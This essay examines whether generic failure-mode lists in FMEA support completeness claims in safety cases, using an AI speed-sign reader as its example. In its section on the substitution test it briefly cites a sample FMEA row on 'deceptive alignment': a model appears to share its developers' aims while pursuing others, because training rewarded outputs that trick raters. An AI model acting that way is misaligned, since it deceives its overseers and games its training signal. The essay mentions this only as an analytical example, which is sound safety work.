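# Generic failure categories in FMEA of AI models, and when a complete list of them supports a safety argument

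## FMEA, functional failure categories and safety arguments

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Engineers usually do it during the design stage, filling in a worksheet with one row for each way an item can fail. *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the technique to a US military procedure of November 1949. Many documents call it FMECA, where the C stands for criticality and means that the analyst also ranks failures by severity and likelihood, but people use the two names interchangeably.

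In functional FMEA, analysts ask how each function could fail, without needing to know how it is implemented. They typically check each function against a short standard list: it could be lost, degraded, intermittent, unintended or wrong. Because the list can be applied to any function, engineers have carried it over from pumps and brakes to software and, more recently, to AI models. Analysts often use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The results support the claim that the analysts have found every way the system can fail. How strongly they support it depends on what makes the list complete.

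### One row of the worksheet

Duphily (2009), in *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide*, works through a small subsystem made up of the motor that unfolds a satellite's solar arrays or antennas and the electronics that drive it. There are two sets of electronics, a main and a backup, but only one motor, which has separate main and backup windings. The electronics include a power supply that converts the spacecraft's 28 volts into lower voltages for the other circuits. Here is one row about that supply, in plain words:

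| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Supply 5 volts to the positioning and drive circuits |
| Failure mode | Over-voltage: the output rises too high |
| Cause | A short circuit through the transistors that regulate the output |
| Effect | The excess voltage overstresses the circuits downstream |
| Severity | 3 on a scale where 1 is loss of the mission and 4 is negligible; 3 means loss of the backup |
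| Control | Two transistors in series, so that both must short before the voltage rises |

People new to the method tend to mix up the second, third and fourth entries. The failure mode is the way the item fails, as seen at its output. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) defines it as "The manner by which a failure is observed", and the NASA handbook *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024) uses similar wording. The cause is the physical process or design defect that starts the failure. The effect is the consequence, which the analyst records for the item itself, for the next level up and for the whole system.

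The same event can appear in different columns of an FMEA table, depending on which component the analyst is examining. For example, over-voltage is the failure mode of the power supply and the cause of a burnt-out drive circuit.

The severity of a failure depends on what the system is doing when it happens. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* uses the example of an aircraft that loses its ability to slow down on the ground, with no warning to the crew. The ministry classes the result as catastrophic during landing, when the aircraft overruns at high speed, but as major during taxiing, when it bumps into a terminal or vehicle at low speed.

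Two ground rules in MIL-STD-1629A matter for what follows. The analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system, and considers a second failure mainly where the first would go undetected. Before filling in any rows, the analyst must also define failure in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. This definition is the specification, which fixes which outputs are correct, for which inputs and at what time. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes are no output, too low an output, too high an output and too much fluctuation, and "too low" has no meaning without the specified limits.

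### Analysis by part and analysis by function

MIL-STD-1629A describes two approaches to FMEA. In the hardware approach, engineers list the parts and work out how each can fail. They need drawings or schematics, and they normally start from the smallest parts and work upwards. In the functional approach, engineers list the outputs the system should produce and work out how each output can fail. They use this approach when they cannot yet say which parts the system will contain, or when the system is too complex to analyse from the smallest parts upwards.

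The failure modes in a hardware analysis come largely from experience. The Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) in the United States published a catalogue of how failures divide among modes for the electronic, mechanical and electromechanical parts on which it had collected data. An analyst can use it to look up how capacitors have failed. In a functional analysis, the failure modes come from the requirement itself, and the entries tend to be negations of it. Duphily's functional worksheet for the satellite motor lists a power supply that "fails to meet output voltage requirements" and a drive circuit that fails to meet its output drive requirements.

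The drive circuit shows the drawback of this. In the functional worksheet it has that single failure mode, with severity 3, because the backup electronics can take over. In the hardware worksheet the same circuit has a more specific failure mode, in which a shorted transistor keeps the output pulse on. That row has severity 1, loss of the mission. Current that never switches off could heat the motor until both windings fail, and then switching to the backup electronics would not help.

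A drive circuit that stays on also fails to meet its requirements, so the functional row already covered the dangerous case. However, it gave the wrong severity and a remedy that might not work. Duphily does raise the overheating problem in the discussion next to the functional worksheet, so somebody who knew the motor had thought of it, but nothing in the wording of the row would have prompted the thought.

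Lundteigen and Rausand call a part-by-part analysis complete "since all components are considered", but warn that a functional analysis is not necessarily complete. The first claim seems too strong, because a full parts list does not guarantee that anyone knows every way each part can fail. The second is right. As the Ministry of Defence points out, if the description of the system leaves out a subsidiary or non-obvious function, the analysis may miss the associated hazards. A functional FMEA can therefore be incomplete because it omits a function, or because it omits a way that a listed function can fail. The generic categories help only with the second kind of omission.

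The functional approach still has the advantage, as the ministry points out, that it can be used before anyone has decided whether hardware, software or a human will perform the function. For AI models it is nearly the only option, because a trained neural network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and no catalogue lists the ways a weight can fail.

### The generic lists

MIL-STD-1629A requires the analyst to examine each output function against, "as a minimum", seven typical failure conditions. The first six are premature operation, failure to operate when required, intermittent operation, failure to stop when required, loss of output or failure during operation, and degraded output or capability. The seventh is "Other unique failure conditions, as applicable", which depend on the system's characteristics and the demands on it. The stated purpose of the list is "To assist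 in assuring that a complete analysis is performed".

A list that ends in "other", as this one does with its seventh item, cannot leave anything out, and neither can some lists without such an item. But the analyst still has to think of the unique conditions that the seventh item covers. Duphily counted MIL-STD-1629A among the cancelled standards in 2009, although Lindsey still lists it as applicable at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The standard excludes software from its scope, but nuclear regulators, among others, later tried generic lists on software.

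The car industry has its own list, probably the one most engineers meet today, in the 2019 FMEA handbook of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). The handbook calls for a measurable function, and a correction sheet (AIAG, 2020) recommends phrasing it as an action verb followed by a noun, so "deliver coolant" would fit. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the handbook's seven categories of function failure. The table applies them to the pump that must deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute and pairs each with the nearest condition in the military standard, though the matches are rough.

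| AIAG/VDA category | What the pump does | Nearest condition in MIL-STD-1629A |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Delivers nothing | Loss of output |
| Partial function | Delivers 60 litres a minute | Degraded output |
| Degraded function | Starts at 105 litres a minute and sinks to 90 over a year | Degraded output |
| Intermittent function | Cuts in and out | Intermittent operation |
| Unintended function | Runs when nobody has switched it on | Premature operation |
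| Exceeding function | Delivers 130 litres a minute | None of its own |
| Delayed function | Starts a minute after the command | Failure to operate on time |

The last two categories were new in 2019. One condition in the military standard, failure to stop when it should, has no row here. In the car industry's scheme, a pump that runs on after the stop command would probably count as an unintended function. According to Campean and colleagues, the handbook's list is explicitly not exclusive, so an analyst may add to it. They value it as a concise way to get engineers thinking quickly about how a function might fail. They also quote a practitioners' rule of thumb that a failure mode is measured in the same unit as the function. For the pump that unit is litres a minute, which is another reason the analysis cannot begin until somebody has written the specification.

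The Ministry of Defence's list includes absent, degraded, incorrect and mistimed functions, and adds human error. Its first entry is normal performance, which requires the analyst to ask what hazards arise when the function does what it should. For example, a radar that transmits on command can injure a technician standing in front of it. Even a complete list of failures would omit this hazard, because nothing has failed.

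### Safety cases and the completeness claim

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Analysts break this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence such as a test, an analysis or an operating record. Most commonly, they break it down by hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. They list the hazards and argue for each one that some control keeps the risk acceptably low.

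If the list has twelve hazards and the evidence for all twelve controls is excellent, the argument shows that the system is acceptably safe with respect to those twelve. To support the top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe overall, it also needs the completeness claim, the premise that no relevant hazard is missing from the list. This premise may take up a single line in the document, but the whole argument can be no stronger than it is.

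It is also the hardest line to review. A reviewer can see from the test report that a control is weak, but a missing hazard has no row, control or test report to find fault with. Reviewers therefore look at how the analysts drew up the list, and the analysts usually point to FMEA. They checked every function against the standard categories, wrote down what they found and concluded that they had identified all the failure modes, which sounds like good evidence.

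### A reader of speed-limit signs

Campean and colleagues apply the categories to an AI module that reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control. The module, typically a neural network, finds the signs in images from a camera on the car, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. It gives the cruise control the speed limit, which can only be one of the values in use in that country, and the distance in metres to the point where the limit begins. It also has to finish each image before the next one arrives. The cruise control then changes the car's speed by itself. Campean and colleagues report that drivers of cars with this kind of feature commonly complain that the car brakes harshly because the module has detected a limit that is too low, or that it breaks the law because the module has missed a sign. The module only produces numbers, and the harm comes through the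 car. This fits what lecturers at Carnegie Mellon University teach, that safety is a property of a whole system and a machine-learning model can't be called safe or unsafe by itself.

The seven categories fit both the sign reader and the pump, and they would fit any other function, whether well or badly designed. So what does an analyst show by saying that the list is complete?

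## Why a generic list can cover every failure

An analyst may well be right to call the sign reader's list complete, even without knowing how the sign reader works, because the generic categories cover more or less every way an output can differ from what it should have been. This argument depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The proof

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes computer failures in a way that makes the proof easy. A system provides a sequence of services, each a particular value delivered at a particular time or within a set interval.

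Take a single occasion, meaning a stretch of time in which the function should either deliver one output or deliver nothing. If an output is due, the occasion is a demand. The function may in fact deliver nothing, or it may deliver some value *v* at some time *t*. Given the inputs so far, the specification marks some of these behaviours as correct. Let *C* be the set of correct behaviours, so that anything outside *C* is a failure. There are four cases:

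1. An output is due, but the function delivers nothing. This is **no output when one is due**.
2. No output is due, but the function delivers one. This is **output when none is due**.
3. An output is due and the function delivers *v* at *t*, which is not in *C*, although *C* does contain *v* at some other time. This is **the right value at the wrong time**.
4. An output is due and the function delivers *v* at *t*, but *C* does not contain *v* at any time. This is **a wrong value**.

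Nothing else can go wrong on that occasion, because an output is either due or not due. If it is due, it either comes or doesn't. If it comes and is a failure, its value either would have been right at another time or would not. Where the specification permits either an output or silence, silence is correct, and the analyst judges any output as if one were due. If the function delivers two outputs when only one was due, the extra one counts as a separate occasion and belongs in case 2. An output that is both wrong and late belongs in case 4, so each failure fits exactly one case.

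The list is complete by construction because the definitions of its cells cover every failure, whatever the system is like. The argument therefore applies to pumps, software and neural networks.

The analyst chooses the length of an occasion, and that choice affects how a failure is classified. Pumfrey notes that most computers built into machines work in short repeating cycles. An output that comes late but within the right cycle is a timing failure, while one that slips into the next cycle counts as no output in the first cycle and an unwanted output in the second. An analyst who chose longer cycles would put the same event in a different cell, but there would still be a cell for it.

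### The four cells and the sign reader

Suppose a car is approaching a 50 km/h sign 120 metres ahead. The specification requires the module to report the speed limit, and the sign's distance to within five metres, before the camera's next image arrives.

| Cell | What the sign reader does |
|---|---|
| No output when one is due | Does not report the sign |
| Output when none is due | Reports a limit of 30 from a sign on a side road |
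| Right value at the wrong time | Reports 50 at 120 metres, but only after several more images have arrived and the car is much closer |
| Wrong value | Reports 80 at 120 metres, or 50 at 200 metres |

The drivers' complaints about missed signs belong in the first cell. Harsh braking for a limit that is too low belongs in the last cell, or in the second if there was no sign.

Campean and colleagues analyse the module's two outputs, the limit and the distance, separately and combine the results into what they call a complete list of function failure modes. They consider this correct because the two can fail independently. For example, the distance may be right when the limit is wrong. They add that if the failures were linked, the analyst would have to account for the correlation. The correlation would affect how likely each combination is, but not whether the list covers it. If the analyst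 treats the limit and the distance as a single value with two parts, an error in either or both counts as a wrong value.

### Failures on one demand and patterns over many

The seven AIAG/VDA categories from the car industry also fit into the four cells. The analyst applies the cells to a pump that runs continuously by dividing time into short intervals and treating each interval as a demand.

| AIAG/VDA category | Cell | Demands affected |
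|---|---|---|
| No function | No output when one is due | All, or all after a certain point |
| Partial function | Wrong value | Usually all |
| Degraded function | Wrong value | The later ones, with a growing error |
| Intermittent function | No output when one is due | Some, with correct ones in between |
| Unintended function | Output when none is due | One is enough |
| Exceeding function | Wrong value | One is enough |
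| Delayed function | Right value at the wrong time | One is enough |

"Degraded" and "intermittent" describe patterns over many demands, so they cannot apply to a single demand. The pump that weakens over a year delivers correct values for months and then wrong ones. On the day its output first drops below 100, that output is indistinguishable from the output of a pump that has always been slightly too weak.

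The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of demands. Each demand has four possible outcomes: correct, no output, the right value at the wrong time, or a wrong value. Ten demands in a row therefore have 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and only one is free of failure. The cells cover all the others, because any faulty sequence contains at least one faulty demand.

However, two patterns built from the same cell can have very different effects. For this reason, Pumfrey divides omission (no output when one is due) into single, repeated and periodic omission. Missing one image in three probably does no harm, because the sign reader tracks signs from one image to the next. If it misses every image as the car approaches the sign, the car goes past at the wrong speed.

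Some requirements apply only to a series of outputs. For example, the pump's flow has a limit on how much it may fluctuate. A flow that swings from 100 to 110 litres a minute and back every second can break this limit without ever leaving the permitted range. To count this as a failure, the specification must make the correct values depend on earlier ones. The proof allows this because the set of correct behaviours can depend on what the function has already done.

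None of the seven categories is specifically for an output that comes too early. Campean and colleagues conclude that analysts would have to classify a correct but early value as an unintended or an intermittent function, depending on the case. They add an "early function" category, partly to remind engineers to consider early outputs and partly so that different teams classify the same event the same way. Neither reason implies that the seven categories failed to cover early outputs.

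### Classifications of computer failures

Researchers on dependable computing have divided up failures in this way for decades, and Pumfrey reviews two of their schemes. Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava arrange failures in a hierarchy where each class is a special case of the one below it. Omission is at the top, because they regard it as a special case of both a timing failure (the output is infinitely late) and a value failure (the value delivered is null). The bottom class, which they call Byzantine, includes every possible failure of the component.

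Bondavalli and Simoncini judge value and time separately. The value can be correct, wrong in a way the recipient can detect, wrong in a way the recipient cannot detect, or missing, and the time can be correct, early, late or infinitely late. Pumfrey points out that "missing" and "infinitely late" seem redundant and appear to be there for symmetry.

Both schemes start from an expected service, and neither has a separate class for an output that nobody asked for. Such an output would fit only the Byzantine class in Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava's hierarchy. Pumfrey added the missing class, which he named commission, when he adapted Bondavalli and Simoncini's classes for a method called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). Analysts using SHARD ask how each information flow in a software design could go wrong. The final version of SHARD has five prompts (omission, commission,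 early, late and value), which are the four cells with timing split in two.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies service failures by whether the content, the timing or both are wrong. A content failure has only wrong content, and a timing failure has only wrong timing. If both are wrong, the failure is a halt when the service stops and erratic otherwise. The paper treats complete silence as a special case of a halt and gives babbling as an example of an erratic failure. An output that nobody asked for would presumably count as erratic too.

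They also classify the same failures in three other ways: by whether the system signals the failure, whether all its users perceive the same thing, and how severe the consequences are. For example, a late output can also be unsignalled and catastrophic. These classifications don't add failures to the list, but they help designers who, for example, want to build a component that fails only by halting.

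### HAZOP guide words and unsafe control actions

Engineers outside computing arrived at similar lists. The chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) in the mid-1960s to examine designs for new plants. In a HAZOP study, a team of about six people goes through the plant one pipeline at a time and applies a set of guide words to properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. When they apply "more" to temperature, they ask what could make the liquid too hot. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, defines a guide word as expressing a specific type of deviation from the design intent. The design intent corresponds to the specification in the proof.

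Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* lists eleven common guide words. "No" means complete negation of the intent. "More" and "less" mean changes in quantity, "as well as" and "part of" mean changes in quality, "reverse" means the logical opposite, and "other than" means complete substitution. "Early", "late", "before" and "after" concern time and order.

The case for these words has traditionally rested on experience. According to Pumfrey, they had evolved over about thirty years, and engineers had become highly confident that an experienced team using them systematically would find an acceptably complete set of hazards in a new chemical plant. This claim is stronger and more useful than saying the list is exhaustive, because it concerns the hazards that teams find in practice. But it is about chemical plants, and Pumfrey reports that people worried about whether the same words would work for software.

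System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that examines the commands a controller gives, whether the controller is a person or a computer. According to the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
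- The command lasts too long or stops too soon, which applies only to continuous commands.

The Handbook describes the four types as "provably complete". It gives no proof, but one is easy to supply. In any hazard involving a command, the controller either gave the command or did not, so the first two types already cover every case. The last two separate out the cases where the problem is timing. Commands with wrong values stay in the second type, as in the Handbook's example of an automatic brake that applies too little braking, or uneven braking, as an aircraft lands.

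The table shows how the schemes line up with the four cells, though some of the matches are rough.

| Cell | SHARD | Avižienis and colleagues | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output when one is due | Omission | Halt | No | Not given |
| Output when none is due | Commission | Erratic | More, as well as | Given |
| Right value at the wrong time | Early, late | Timing | Early, late, before, after | Too early, too late, out of order, stopped too soon, applied too long |
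| Wrong value | Value | Content, or erratic if the timing is wrong too | More, less, part of, reverse, other than | Given |

Unlike the others, STPA treats a control action as unsafe if it leads to a hazard in some context and a worst-case environment, even if the action meets the specification. This makes STPA less vulnerable to a bad specification, but its results depend on analysts listing the right hazards and commands.

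The claim of completeness also applies only to the types. The Handbook allows each type to contain zero, one or several unsafe control actions, and requires the analyst to describe the context of each action. Braking is necessary during landing but dangerous during a normal take-off, so "the controller gives the brake command" is not an unsafe control action until the analyst specifies the context.

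### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a specification that defines whether each possible behaviour is correct. The analysis must also include every channel through which the function delivers outputs, and it must count side effects on other components as outputs.

The proof assumes that the specification determines whether an output was due. Suppose a speed limit sign reads 50, a panel underneath restricts it to lorries, and the specification does not mention such panels. If the sign reader in a passenger car reports 50, whether an output was due is undetermined, so the event does not belong in any cell. Two analysts could disagree in good faith about whether anything failed. This is the usual situation for general-purpose AI models, which nobody has fully specified.

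A specification can also be complete but wrong. If the engineers forgot about the panels and required the module to report every number in a red circle, then 50 is the correct output by that specification, even though the car slows down for no reason. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, because they define failure against what the system is meant to do. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Pumfrey likewise wants analysts to judge safety against the intent of the system. If outputs are judged against intent, the four cells are still exhaustive, but the analyst no longer has a document to check the outputs against.

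Now suppose the module also sends the speed limit to the dashboard, but the analyst has listed only the output to the cruise control. The module sends the correct limit, 50, to the cruise control and 80 to the dashboard. A driver who has switched the cruise control off relies on the dashboard and drives too fast. The listed output was correct, so no row in the analysis covers this failure. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that different users of a system perceive differently inconsistent, or Byzantine, failures (a narrower meaning of Byzantine than Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava's). An analyst can find such failures only by including both users, here the cruise control and the dashboard.

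Side effects are harder to deal with. Suppose the neural network needs more processor time when the scene is crowded, and it shares a computer with the emergency-braking software. The network could delay emergency braking while reporting every sign correctly and on time.

Pumfrey found a similar problem in a case study of a computer-assisted braking system. He had assumed that analysts could examine the application software alone and leave others to show that the hardware and operating system were safe. But the design had three processors that communicated over a shared connection, and some of its safety features worked by altering the system's timing. Pumfrey concluded that the analysis could not leave out the hardware and operating system, so he recorded their contributions to hazards and left other analyses to follow them up. He later developed a separate method for the interactions between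 software and hardware, organised around the resources involved, and tried it on a cockpit display in which software of different criticality ran on the same processor.

An analyst can bring side effects into the proof by listing processor time, memory, heat and electrical interference as further outputs and setting a limit for each. Exceeding a limit is then a wrong value. But the proof does not help decide whether the list of side effects is complete, which requires knowledge of the particular computer and what else runs on it.

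### Partitions and prompts

Each failure belongs in exactly one of the four cells, but the lists that engineers use overlap. If a message arrives with one of its items missing, a SHARD analyst can enter it as an omission or as a wrong value, and Pumfrey thinks either is fine provided the analyst treats similar cases alike. Campean and colleagues find that when a speed limit arrives late, the failure could be an intermittent function if the system can compensate for the delay, or no function if the delay is significant. They are wary of letting engineers choose between these by their consequences, because that would mix up failure modes with effects, so they want the specification to grade the delays in advance.

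Overlap does little harm because the lists are there to make people think. The IEC standard describes deviations as "triggering devices" that stimulate the team to imagine how something might happen and what might follow. Pumfrey learned this from a SHARD trial in which he supplied a table of more precise guide words for each type of data, such as "stuck at 0" for a yes-or-no signal. The team took a long time to agree on the words, kept having to revise them, and then had to go back over finished pages. They said they would much rather have worked with the six basic classes the method had at that stage. Pumfrey concluded that guide words matter most as "discussion starters".

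A prompt helps only if somebody thinks of something in response. Pumfrey distinguishes the possible deviations of a system, which only a perfect observer could list, from the deviations that analysts consider when they apply the guide words. He expects the analysts' set to include some impossible deviations and almost certainly to omit some possible ones. This is compatible with the proof that the categories cover every possible deviation, because analysts write individual rows, and a row under "wrong value" may describe one wrong value out of thousands.

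The "other" item at the end of the US military standard's list is an easier way to make a list exhaustive. HAZOP's "other than", which Pumfrey describes as a catch-all, works in a similar way, as does the Byzantine class in Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava's hierarchy. With an item like this, the rest of the list doesn't need to be sensible. "The pump catches fire, the pump turns blue, or something else happens" covers every event that could involve a pump. The four cells are much better organised, but they rely partly on the same device, because the wrong-value cell holds every value the specification does not allow, and those values may have nothing else in common.

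## When a complete list says nothing about safety

Suppose the analysts write in the safety case that they have identified every failure mode of the sign reader, and cite the four cells as proof. Their statement is true, but it would also be true of a module that ignored the camera and reported a random speed limit for every image, because that module's failures also fall into the four cells. The statement therefore doesn't help a reviewer determine which of the two modules is in the car.

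This is vacuous completeness, where the claim that a list is complete would hold just as surely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, and so gives the reviewer no evidence about whether the system is safe. The claim can still be true, and anyone can prove it for the four cells.

Three other faults look similar but need different remedies.

**The list has gaps.** A post on the forum LessWrong, *the most common bad argument in these parts*, describes people who rule out a few specific possibilities and conclude that nothing is left. In one example, someone lists the main ways an AI could kill everyone (a pandemic, nuclear war, chemical weapons) and decides that none would be likely to work. This conclusion assumes there are no other ways, so the remedy is to look for more. But adding items can't improve the coverage of the four cells, because they already include every failure.

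**The list is too coarse for one purpose.** A team could sort the sign reader's errors into limits that are too high and limits that are too low. The team can use these categories to work out which errors make the car speed up, but not to choose which road signs to photograph for testing. It can keep the list and split the categories further when it plans the tests.

**Nobody can check the claim.** "We have identified every kind of weather that confuses the module" is true of some modules and false of others, so settling it would be very informative, but it isn't clear how anyone could. This differs from a vacuous claim, which is easy to check but has the same answer for every system.

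### The step from categories to failures

In *DesCert* (2022), which describes a way of developing software together with the evidence for certifying it, the requirements process starts with a list of the hazards "and an argument that this enumeration is exhaustive". A generic list seems to supply that argument ready-made:

1. Every failure falls into one of the listed categories.
2. The analysts have analysed every listed category.
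3. Therefore the analysts have analysed every failure.

The four-cell proof shows that every failure falls into a category, and a filled-in worksheet shows that every category has been analysed. The conclusion that every failure has been analysed is still false for nearly any real component, because "analysed" means something different when applied to a failure. In practice, analysing a category means writing at least one row under it. Analysing a failure means working out what would cause it, what it would do and whether the control would stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies calls this kind of argument equivocation, because it exploits the ambiguity of a term that occurs at least twice.

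A single row for the sign reader can leave out a lot. If the country uses ten speed limits, the module can misread a sign in 90 ways, since each true limit has nine wrong answers. An analyst might write one row for all of them: the module reports the wrong limit because rain has blurred the image, the car travels at the wrong speed, and the driver can override it.

If the module reads an 80 sign as 30, the car brakes hard in fast traffic, and a cap on how sharply the cruise control may brake would help. If it reads a 30 sign as 80, the car accelerates down a residential street, and the cap does not help. A sticker on the sign could cause either error on a dry day. The single row covers all 90 errors in the sense that each is a wrong limit, but nobody has thought about most of them.

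*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a stricter method for building safety cases, has a rule that covers the missing step. An argument that goes through a list item by item needs evidence that the list is complete and also that "the claim distributes over its elements". The items in the sign reader's list are large groups of failures, so whatever the analysts claim about a group must also hold for each failure in it. It does if the claim is that the car ignores every output in a category, but not if the claim is that the category has a row in the worksheet.

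Bloomfield and Rushby's later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), adds that an argument over hazards must consider all of them "both individually and in combination". An FMEA normally considers failures one at a time, so it would not meet this requirement even if every row were perfect.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies in three real safety cases. Two of them read each case independently and then agreed on a final count. They found 29 fallacies in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace and two in a case for a Swiss radioactive waste store. In the case about vertical distance, one reader flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18, so they overlapped on only four of the 29,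 partly because one reader stopped marking a fallacy that kept recurring.

From this exercise and five general catalogues of fallacies, they compiled a list of 33 for safety engineers. One group, circular reasoning, includes arguments that define a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true. An analyst who counts "wrong value" as a single failure mode and then claims to have identified all the failure modes is making more or less this kind of argument, though no fallacy on the list is called vacuous completeness. The list also includes equivocation.

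Their worked example is an argument that begins "All of the credible hazards have been identified" and then cites the absence of evidence for any others. They call this arguing from ignorance, because the argument's author hasn't reported any effort to find such evidence. The argument is no longer fallacious if its author can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing. The four-cell proof involves no searching, although a generic list can look like the result of a search. An analyst could write out the proof without having seen the sign reader.

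Two of the faults they found in the aviation cases resemble the faulty inference. One argument was that there was sufficient evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of its four supporting statements had any bearing on validity. The other three were that various aspects of the training had been specified, much as an analyst might report that every category has a row. The other fault was in the case for the whole of European airspace. It had two arguments, one of which went through the airspace region by region, but neither dealt with what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Even if the regions covered the whole airspace and each was safe, the airspace as a whole might not be.

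### The substitution test

Reviewers can test for vacuous completeness without probability theory. They replace the component with a quite different one and check whether the list or the completeness claim has to change. Renaming, such as turning kilometres an hour into litres a minute, doesn't count as a change. If nothing else has to change, the list and the claim don't depend on the component and can't be evidence about it.

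The four cells apply unchanged to the sign reader and the pump, but the row "reports 80 because of a number on the back of a lorry" applies only to the sign reader, because the pump does not read numbers on vehicles.

Published entries for AI systems tend to fall somewhere between these two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample FMEA row for training a model on human ratings of its outputs. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", which roughly means that the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The listed cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the raters. This row would make no sense for a pump, but it would apply unchanged to any model trained on human ratings.

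*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has a longer list that includes brittleness (small changes in the input cause large errors), miscalibration (the model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy), hallucination and timeouts. Most of the list would apply to a sign reader, a chatbot and a program that reads X-rays.

Both lists are more specific than the four cells, so a pump is too easy a test for them. A harder test is to replace the component with a worse version of itself, such as a sign reader trained on a tenth of the images. Much of a good list would still apply, since lorries might confuse both versions, but the list might no longer be complete. Forty specific ways of misreading a sign could well be all there are for the carefully trained module, while the badly trained one would probably fail in other ways too. "Brittleness" and "wrong value" would cover the failures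 of both.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids such broad categories by putting two incidents in the same failure mode only if the same concrete mitigation would catch both. Generic advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a mitigation.

Engineers who verify hardware and software mathematically use a similar test called vacuity checking. They write a requirement as a logical formula, and a program called a model checker determines whether a model of the system satisfies it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which a system satisfies if it never produces a request. To detect this, the engineers replace part of the formula, here the part about acknowledgments. If the requirement still holds whatever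 formula they substitute, that part has no effect on whether the system satisfies the requirement. For a part that occurs only once, substituting "true" or "false" is enough.

Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Engineers still use the idea of vacuity, for example in *LASA* (2025), where language models help to write security properties for chips. The requirement about acknowledgments is vacuous only for systems that never produce a request, but a generic list's claim that every failure falls into one of the four cells is vacuous for every system.

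### The same point in probabilities

In the 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. They measure this with a formula that the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Let *C* be the claim that the car is acceptably safe with this sign reader, and let *E* be the evidence. The weight of the evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

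P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the car is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the car is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds on safety after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the car is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The evidence is that every failure of the sign reader falls into one of the four cells. This is certain whether or not the car is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, and the reviewer's confidence stays at 90%.

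Now suppose the analysts have listed specific ways of misreading signs, and an outside team spends two weeks trying to make the module fail in a way that isn't on the list. Using invented numbers, say the chance that the team finds nothing new is 0.8 if the car is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe.

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.9 |
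|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure falls into one of the four cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The outside team finds nothing new | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.97 |
| The outside team finds a new failure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The outside team's work can raise the reviewer's confidence only if it could also have lowered it. Before the two weeks begin, the reviewer should expect their confidence afterward to be, on average, exactly 0.9.

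A reviewer may not notice that the generic list has added nothing. Someone who is 90% confident that the system is safe after reading the completeness claim may credit the claim, even though they were already 90% confident before reading it. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that confidence in a claim can be high because the prior was high, with the evidence contributing little. They recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. A failure falling into one of the four cells is never surprising, so it does not provide that kind of evidence.

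They also give an example from testing in the 2020 paper, where a safety case cites a report that the system "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. They propose changing the claim to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures observed, which would be hard for an unreliable system to achieve when N is large.

The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on these probabilities and prefer judgments such as low, medium and high. They report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from each by altering its own examples. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) presents a new method.

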